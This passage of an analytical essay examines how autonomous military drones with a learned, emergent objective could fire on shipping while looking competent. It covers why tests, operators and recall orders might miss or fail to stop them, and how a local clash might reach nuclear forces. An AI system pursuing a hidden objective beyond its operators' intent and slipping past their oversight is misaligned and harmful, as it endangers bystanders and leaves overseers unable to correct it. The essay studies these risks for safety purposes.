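An action that an aggressor would be reluctant to take is much more persuasive. If 70% of innocent owners would withdraw their drones at once but only 10% of aggressors would, a withdrawal would lower the analysts' estimate of the probability that the owner is an aggressor from 69% to 24%, or from 90% to 56%. But it would also leave the convoy unguarded, and it is possible only if the drones still obey a recall.

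In 1988 the United States could not convince Iran's leaders that it had shot down an airliner by accident, even though its explanation was fairly simple. On 3 July the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which used the automated Aegis combat system, mistook the Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, and Iranian leaders still bring it up decades later, according to The Forge. But the disbelief did not lead to a wider war, and Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq later that month.

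The basic problem is that an adversary has no direct knowledge of the owner's intentions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* describes Payne's simulation of nuclear crises between AI models, in which only the player that suffers an accident knows it was one. A channel set up before a crisis might make denials of intent easier to check, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents for that purpose.

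### Malfunction as a way out

Doubt about the cause can also help to calm a crisis. Leys explores this through five invented crises, offered as illustrations and not predictions. In one, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian-Turkish border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians in Turkish airspace. Russia suspects that the autonomous targeting system malfunctioned, but nobody can check. Turkey demands that the United States, its NATO ally, take military action.

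Leys suggests that Washington could treat the shooting as an accident, whatever it privately believed, and call for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. He writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." But he accepts that leaders might hold the owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

The example is less reassuring than it seems, because the government looking for a way to avoid fighting is the American one, which has lost nobody. Turkey has lost the politicians and wants retaliation. The scenario therefore explains how an ally could avoid being drawn in better than it explains how the victim might be persuaded not to retaliate.

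In Leys's second crisis, a Chinese drone over the South China Sea harasses an American F-35 fighter escorted by four autonomous aircraft. One escort calculates that the fighter is in danger and, being too close to shoot, rams the drone. The two governments accuse each other of recklessness and send more crewless patrols, but nobody has died, so neither is under much pressure to retaliate. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous.

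Uncertainty offered Washington an excuse in the Turkish case, but it makes matters worse in his fifth crisis. An American autonomous aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks first. Both machines and their logs are destroyed, so neither government can establish why either machine acted as it did. Each government accuses the other of provoking the conflict, and a war follows.

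Leys doesn't give a rule for telling which outcome to expect, but part of the answer may be how suspicious the governments were beforehand. Suppose the rival navy in the invented strait thinks that attacking over a malfunction would be four times as bad as leaving a real blockade unanswered. If p is its estimate of the chance of intent, force is the better choice only when

p > 4 × (1 − p), or p > 80%.

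The analysts who started at 20% and reached 69% would advise holding back, while those who started at 50% and reached 90% would advise attacking. On these figures, a government would accept the excuse of a malfunction in calmer times but reject it in a crisis, when the excuse would be most useful. If its leaders thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and they would attack in both cases.

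### Experiments on lost drones

Better evidence supports the idea that governments react mildly when they lose a machine. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this comparison and then tests the idea with wargames.

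Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had half an hour to respond to a written scenario in which a fictional country used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, also fictional. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

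None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams that recommended strikes would all have been in the crewed games only one time in 35. The sample is tiny, but the result is hard to attribute to chance.

The discussions help explain the gap. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending the enemy a bill. They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Players who had lost a crew were angrier and more willing to take risks, and two of the three teams planned to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies.

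Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, so they seemed to care about more than deaths. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones add new rungs to the escalation ladder, because states can clash over them without escalating as far as they would over a crewed aircraft.

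The Forge draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar evidence. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries. Lin-Greenberg counts this response as restraint, whereas The Forge counts it as escalation into another domain and argues that the absence of a crew was almost certainly one factor in Iran's decision to shoot. In 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors, and The Forge argues that the absence of a crew encouraged the pilot's recklessness.

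Both arguments could be right, because one concerns how governments respond to an incident and the other concerns how many incidents occur. Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect a mild response, and reports seeing this in another of his wargames. If drones tripled the number of incidents but halved the chance that each one escalated, there would still be 50% more escalations.

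### Reactions when the machine does the killing

In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, a hostile state deliberately shoots down a drone. His results provide little evidence about how a government would respond if drones attacked people in fishing boats, as they do in the invented scenario.

In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) report two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one, an accident with a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Since the event was an accident in both versions, this suggests that a government could believe the owner's denial and still want to strike back. In the invented strait, blaming the machine might therefore make things worse, even if the explanation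 were true.

The study also found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had, which could slow a crisis down. If the rival navy's evidence of a blockade came from an AI system, its leaders might want more confirmation before acting.

Research on civilian accidents is consistent with the result on retaliation. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments that presented the same event, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, as the action of either a person or a machine. People were less forgiving of the machine, especially when the accident caused physical harm. But the participants weren't deciding whether to go to war, and a leader who blames a machine might still decide that a war isn't worth fighting.

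Little other research exists to resolve this question. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public, including one on how much people blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. They describe existing research on public attitudes to military AI as "quite thin", with often inconsistent findings. Nearly all the experiments discussed here also used American participants, and officials in another country might react differently.

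The evidence favours the optimists when a state loses only machines and counts against them when a machine kills people. Both situations could arise in the invented strait. If the rival navy responded by sinking a few drones, no crew would die, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the owner might limit itself to protests or a show of force. If the owner had begun to suspect a fault, it might even welcome the loss of the drones.

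That restraint has limits. Lin-Greenberg expects a stronger response if losses mount until they seriously weaken a military, and a state with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. In the invented example, the owner has only twenty drones, and they are guarding merchant ships with people on board. If the owner still believed its drones were doing their job, it could take an attack on them as the start of an attack on the convoy.

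## Why operators may not notice or stop the behaviour in time

An emergent goal in the hypothetical drones would be hard to catch because the drones would look competent at every stage. If their owner did catch the fault early, the rival navy would never have to interpret it. Engineers might find it in tests before the drones sail, or an officer might spot it during the mission. If both missed it, the owner could still try to call the drones home.

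### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the engineers run 300 trials and the drones behave properly in every one. If the drones fail in a share p of missions, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate when the number of trials is large. After 300 clean trials, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Twenty drones sailing once a day would complete 20,000 missions in under three years, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 200 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 20,000 missions, the engineers would need 60,000 clean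 trials, which would take more than 16 years at ten a day.

The 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate. Engineers who can read a weapon's targeting rule may have good reason to believe the real rate is far lower, but with a learned policy they have less to go on besides the trials. They could run 60,000 trials in a simulator, but the result would apply only to the simulator's version of the strait.

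The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers ran ten scenarios thirty times each, and the drones did much the same thing every time, they would learn little more than from ten trials. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

An even bigger assumption is that wartime missions will resemble the tests. Suppose every trial included a convoy but 2% of wartime missions do not, and the drones close the strait whenever there is no convoy to guard. They would wrongly close it in 400 of 20,000 missions, and no number of trials with a convoy would reveal the problem.

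More testing can even make a weapon perform worse elsewhere if engineers keep adjusting it to suit the test site. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that engineers train on data from many environments but validate only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to European conditions may make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them.

### What the officer ashore can see

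The officer's screen shows where the drones are and which vessels they have driven off. It doesn't show the policy's objective, and engineers couldn't easily add it, because a neural network may not store its objective in readable form. A drone turning towards an approaching boat looks the same whether it is guarding a merchant ship or clearing the strait of all vessels. An officer who expects trouble in a crisis might attribute even forty engagements a day to a bolder enemy and not suspect the drones.

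Shots fired with no convoy at sea would be much more revealing. Engineers could set an alarm for any shot fired far from a merchant ship without understanding the network. But somebody would have to think of this alarm beforehand, as with the missing rule about fishing boats.

The number of drones makes the officer's job harder. As a fleet grows, operators have to divide their attention between single drones and the wider mission, and *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, notes that this can erode their grasp of the situation. Researchers use a measure known as "fan-out" to estimate how many drones one person can handle. In its simplest form,

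fan-out = activity time / interaction time,

where activity time is how long a drone works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If the officer can leave each drone alone for ten minutes and needs thirty seconds to check it, one officer can manage twenty. If it takes three minutes to find out why a drone fired, the number falls to three. Missiles that cover 10 km in half a minute would also usually hit before the officer's next look.

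In DARPA trials in mock towns, a single commander directed a much larger group, a swarm of more than 100 vehicles. Oregon State University reports that the commanders picked a "play", as an American football quarterback does, and made small adjustments instead of driving each vehicle. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, reports that their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Giving orders to 100 machines, as these commanders did, is easier than noticing that a few of them are pursuing something else.

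*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice a drone disappearing from a swarm. The researchers showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours and asked them to name the colour of the drone that vanished partway through each clip. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy dropped when the swarm suddenly grew by eight drones. The researchers point out that software could often flag a real drone failure automatically. Such software could detect a drone that disappears, but a drone with the wrong objective would still be reporting normally.

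### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software labelled the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

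- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about, so it did not answer Patriot's signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
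- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the order caused it to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

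Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a review of the shootdowns, had warned in 1992 about relying on automation in air defence. Army tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified what it was tracking. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that operators' training did not include information about it.

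The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which nine enemy missiles appeared among 41,000 coalition flights. It added that some 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. If the units made two million observations, two mistaken shots would be an error rate of one in a million. Testers would need three million trials without an error to rule out a rate that high.

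Patriot followed written rules and made recognition errors, so these incidents are evidence about supervision rather than emergent goals. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that "positive human control" can mean little more than having somebody at the console. The officer in the invented strait has days to react, far longer than the Patriot crews had, but has to recognise a pattern that no single engagement would reveal.

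### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

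Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, though the differences are modest. Some of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake.

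In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to become US Army officers, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those rounds include some in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

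Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, which suggests that distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure may be too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 easier rounds should have included advice. The study's total is 516, which is close enough to suggest that it includes rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject.

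Operators who distrust a system too much can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The experiment's most important limitation for the case of the invented drones is that it measured only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, such as an officer doing nothing because the drones have raised no alarm. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing was relevant, but a record of 300 clean trials could lead an officer to trust the drones in conditions that the trials left out.

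The Patriot crews trusted the system partly because the Army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault with the organisation when its procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In such cases, teaching individuals about automation bias may not help much.

### Recall without a link

Once the officer realises that something is wrong, they can order the drones home, but jamming may drown out the order. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 2 km from a drone can match the signal of a transmitter 40 km away with 1/400 of the power. Encryption stops an enemy from forging a recall order, but it doesn't prevent jamming.

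However, jamming is rarely total. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, describes an intense contest over frequencies in Ukraine, in which drone operators exploit momentary weaknesses. A recall order is very short, so a gap of a second or two in the jamming might be enough to transmit one if the drones can still receive orders.

Communication is harder underwater, even without enemy interference. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. Sound travels much further, but it carries little data and can be hard to pick out from other noise. A submersible may have to surface to receive orders. If it did so every twelve hours, a recall would reach it six hours late on average. Surfacing also risks giving away its position, so its operators might want it to surface less often in a crisis, when a quick recall would matter most.

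Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it returns to port or holds its fire, an enemy can remove the convoy's escort with a jammer, so a navy has a strong reason to let it carry on. *GURU* cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. The Molniya drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. An enemy can't jam orders to a weapon that has no receiver, but its owner can't call it back. If a weapon has a receiver but is instructed to carry on without contact, a fault will continue until the link returns.

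One compromise is a permission that expires. Suppose the hypothetical drones could fire only if they had received permission within the past six hours. At 40 shots a day, they would fire about ten more times after the owner stopped renewing it, even if no recall got through. But an enemy could disarm the escort by jamming the link for six hours. A shorter time limit would reduce the damage from a fault but make the drones easier to disarm.

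### Military caution and interpretability tools

Armed forces have good reason to distrust weapons they can't control, since their own people are often the closest targets. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this left the units largely unable to fight, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for them to get permission. The Army later added oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's labels, although it did not make their training much longer. American policy also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the Pentagon fields them, and the X-62A carried safety pilots on its test flights.

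Some newer evidence also shows caution. More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned the other way. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. But the cadets answered the survey in safety, and they may be less cautious in a war where speed is an advantage. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven system brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. People still made the decisions, but with less time for doubt. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that Ukraine already uses drone swarms and that NATO must follow quickly, and that kind of pressure makes thousands of extra trials less likely.

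Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, might catch what behavioural tests miss. Engineers could look for a signal inside the drones' network that tracks whether a convoy is present, then change it and see whether the drones still fire. If the change made no difference, that would be a strong warning before the drones sailed. But engineers who thought to check the convoy's role could do so more easily by removing it from the simulator. The tools would be most useful if they could reveal an objective that nobody had suspected.

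There is little evidence that interpretability tools can identify the goal a weapon has learned. Even in CoinRun, a simple video game, the critic's values would have misled anyone who used them to infer the agent's goal. Simmons-Elder and colleagues warned in 2025 that people may be unable to audit the decisions of military AI models with high confidence. There is no well-known public test of interpretability tools on an armed drone's policy. Even a good tool would mainly help engineers before deployment. To help the officer ashore, it would have to run on the drones during the mission and report over the same link that the enemy is trying to jam.

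## How a local clash could affect nuclear forces

If both states were nuclear powers, a fight over the invented strait could damage equipment that their nuclear forces depend on, trap or expose missile submarines, or frighten leaders into preparing to launch sooner. This could happen even though the twenty sea drones carry no nuclear weapons and neither government has let a machine decide anything about using such weapons.

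### Posen on conventional war

This worry is much older than machine learning. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they never wanted to make. In a later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he studied the military competition in Europe in the 1980s and concluded that nuclear escalation could grow out of ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air, without a freak accident or anyone preferring a nuclear war.

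Posen's clearest example is the US Navy's plan in the 1980s to enter Soviet home waters early in a war and attack Soviet nuclear missile submarines with conventional weapons. In Filipoff's interview *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen says this would have turned the conventional phase of the war into the first phase of an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Soviet leaders might have seen it that way too, and used nuclear weapons to warn the Americans off. Posen also feared that the Navy would want to send its submarines in during a crisis, before any war, because a missile submarine is easiest to follow as it leaves port. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have reacted as he feared, since the war never came.

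*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines how AI affects Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and frightens a rival that can't tell defence from preparation for attack. The second is the fog of war, or confusion about what is happening and why. The third is offensive military doctrine, which calls for striking first or deep into enemy territory. Johnson argues that AI makes all three worse by helping conventional weapons find nuclear ones, flooding leaders with unreliable information and leaving them less time to think.

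Johnson argues that what a rival believes about the weapons matters more than what they can do. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. An emergent goal would add to the uncertainty in an unusual way. Posen and Johnson mostly discuss operations that a commander has ordered for some reason, which a rival with good enough intelligence could in principle discover, but in the invented strait no commander's reason lies behind what the weapons do.

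### Radars and satellites with two jobs

Specialists use "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and conventional forces become intertwined. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, by teams from Russia and China, includes under this term missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, support structures shared by nuclear and conventional forces, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons or their command systems.

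Acton (2018) explains in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that American early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack but also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ballistic missiles. A country losing a conventional war might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through. Washington would then have to guess whether that was the reason for the attack or whether a nuclear strike was coming.

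Acton expected the United States to end up with only six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, plus a handful of backups on the ground and in aircraft. In 2018, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Acton considered such a response wildly disproportionate because destroying a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody.

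Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons are getting better at reaching command systems. Nuclear forces rely more on equipment that conventional forces also use. The United States has cut back on spares to save money. And American, Russian and Chinese war plans include attacks on the other side's command systems.

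*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, warns that autonomous systems could hit targets nobody chose, unlike an incidental attack, where someone picks the target for a conventional purpose. A weapon might strike part of a regional command system that is linked to the nuclear one, or cyber software might accidentally enter a sensitive military network. The paper mostly uses "autonomous" for systems that follow hand-written rules, so this danger doesn't depend on emergent goals. But an emergent goal would make repeated hits more likely, because the weapon would keep attacking whatever its objective covered.

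Suppose the rival state keeps a radar ship in the invented strait, which tracks aircraft for its navy and also watches for missiles heading towards its nuclear bases. The drones treat the ship like any other vessel and sink it. The rival loses part of its nuclear warning system in the middle of a crisis, and the drones' owner may not know that the ship had a nuclear role.

The best argument against alarm is that past attacks on nuclear-capable weapons and early-warning radars have not led to nuclear war. Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have struck dual-capable systems before. It suggests that entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, may even deter attacks, because leaders decide that the target is too risky. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar near Armavir that belongs to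 Russia's nuclear early-warning network, and in June 2025 they destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to either attack. In November 2026 Ukraine struck a radar in the Smolensk region that Russian troops had turned towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026).

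These cases are evidence against the theory, and they are stronger than any evidence for it. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think the attacks were the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If the United States attacked China's warning radars, China could not so easily rule out that an American nuclear strike had begun.

### Submarines behind a closed strait

Missile submarines are often the most secure part of a second-strike force because they are very hard to find at sea. Suppose the rival keeps four of them at a base behind the invented strait, with one on patrol and three in harbour, and that the channel is so shallow that they must leave on the surface with escorts. In a crisis, the rival would normally send the three in harbour to sea, but drones that fire on every vessel would keep them in port, where they are easy targets.

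Suppose each submarine at sea independently has a 90% chance of surviving a surprise nuclear attack, and a submarine in port has no chance. With all four at sea, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With only one at sea, it is 1 in 10. By keeping the other three in port, the drones would greatly weaken the rival's deterrent without firing at any submarine.

Closing the strait would hardly matter if the rival also had twenty missile launchers on trucks. If each had an even chance of surviving, the chance of losing all twenty would be about one in a million. Both calculations assume that each submarine or launcher survives or is lost independently of the others. An enemy that discovered a new way of finding them might threaten them all at once.

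The rival would also have some time, because the submarine already on patrol might carry food for three months, and a closure of a few days wouldn't end its patrol. The pressure would come from the crisis itself, because the government would have given the order to put to sea and found that its navy couldn't carry it out.

Drones could also follow submarines instead of blocking them. A drone that had learned to stay close to unfamiliar vessels might trail a submarine leaving harbour, where Posen thought trailing was easiest. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green doubt that cheap drones could do this well enough to threaten a whole fleet. The drones must detect the submarine, identify it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. They must also send data through water, which carries signals poorly, while the other side jams and deceives them. For a disarming attack, they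 must do all this for every submarine at nearly the same time.

The number of drones needed to find a submarine depends heavily on location. As a rough example, if each drone can hear a submarine 2 km away, five drones spaced 4 km apart could cover a strait 20 km across. But if they lost contact in the open sea for six hours, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 56 km of its last known position, and covering that whole area at once would take at least 770 drones.

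The invented strait is therefore close to the best case for the drones. Even there, the 2019 paper predicts that a submarine's protectors would use decoys and jamming or destroy the drones. That would probably keep the submarines safe, but the rival navy would have to open fire to protect its deterrent, which could worsen the crisis. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest, however, that the drones' owner might not retaliate strongly if it lost nothing else.

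A government may also act on a false belief about what drones can do. If it wrongly concluded that the drones could find its submarines, it might put its nuclear forces on higher alert or let field commanders order a launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green consider such steps destabilising whether or not the fear behind them is well founded.

### Launch on warning and delegated authority

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Delegated launch authority means allowing commanders below the national leader to order a launch, usually in case the leader is dead or out of contact. Both make it harder for an enemy to destroy a nuclear force before it can respond, but they also make a mistaken launch easier.

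Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles. If 80 would survive a surprise attack, launching on warning saves at most 20, so its leaders can wait to check the warning. If only 5 would survive, launching on warning saves up to 95. Strategists call the second situation "use it or lose it", and Johnson expects conventional weapons with AI to push more states towards it. He also draws on psychological research to argue that leaders tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

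Speed could have a similar effect. If autonomous weapons fight faster than people can follow, a government might fear losing a conventional war before it had made a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human decision-making a "battlefield singularity". The Soviet Union prepared for a comparable loss of human control with a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

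The best current evidence about launch on warning comes from China. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, write that China has built large radars and infrared satellites that would let it retaliate before an incoming strike lands. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom think China probably has no such firm requirement, and that its researchers prefer to combine data from all sensors into a single fast assessment. They also say that outsiders can't judge this with high confidence and that automated retaliation is unlikely.

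Requiring two sensors to agree makes false alarms much rarer if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on one day in 100. Both would do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. (Real systems should do far better.) If a stray drone then destroyed the radar, the government would have to choose between trusting the satellites alone, with a false alarm every 100 days on average, and giving up launch on warning until it had repaired the radar. It would face that choice when it most feared an attack. Merging the sensors' data can also hide reliance on a single sensor, because an operator who sees only the combined result may not know whether both sensors detected an attack or one gave a high-confidence reading.

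People can still catch a false alarm, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he had no particular reason to think a war had begun. An officer who had just heard about a sunken radar ship would have such a reason, and so might be more likely to believe the alarm.

On its own, a fight over a strait probably wouldn't bring leaders to this point. Losing a few patrol boats to drones doesn't threaten a nuclear force, however fast it happens. Leaders would get there only if the fighting spread to air defences, command posts or missile bases, or if the drones had already hit a warning radar or trapped the submarines.

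### Horowitz's reasons for doubt

Michael Horowitz, a coauthor of the 2019 paper who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, makes the fullest case against alarm in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He mainly argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. In the earlier example, a state that expects 80 of its 100 missiles to survive gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system.

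Horowitz also argues that many frightening scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, so they dislike handing decisions to a machine. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they know a nuclear warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and it has since agreed with China that humans should control nuclear weapons.

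He is sceptical about the threat to nuclear forces too. To destroy truck-mounted missile launchers, an attacker must know where they all are, send their locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. At sea, watching even the British and Chinese submarines that pass through narrow waters would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to advance as well as AI. Nuclear powers already have plans for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine deterrence.

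AI might even help by detecting missile launches sooner, which would give leaders more time to decide, and by giving them a clearer picture of an adversary's forces, which could reassure them that no attack was under way. Johnson also accepts this, and thinks better warning could be especially useful to countries with poorer sensors. The 2019 paper adds that cheap drones might narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, making the weaker side less reliant on nuclear weapons.

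Horowitz says the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, and this applies to his own argument as much as to the alarming ones. The limited historical evidence supports him. The 2019 paper reports no known case of a war starting by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear strategy, notes that fear of inadvertent escalation can deter states from going to war.

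He concedes that users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves, and he considers the early period the most dangerous. Drones with learned policies would presumably start out in that period. He also concedes that the threat to second-strike forces would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. The average forecast in a 2017 survey he cites was that AI able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, and AI has easily beaten that forecast. Batteries and underwater communications have advanced much more slowly, so his doubts about hunting submarines hold up better than the forecast does.

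### Human decisions under pressure

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees with Horowitz that governments won't hand launch decisions to machines. It argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share it. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

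It then argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, in three ways. Governments believe that whoever falls behind in AI may never catch up, so the arms race makes them feel less secure. They can't measure an enemy's software the way they can count its ships, so they are more likely to misjudge its strength. New weapons also leave less time to think. According to the commentary, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten.

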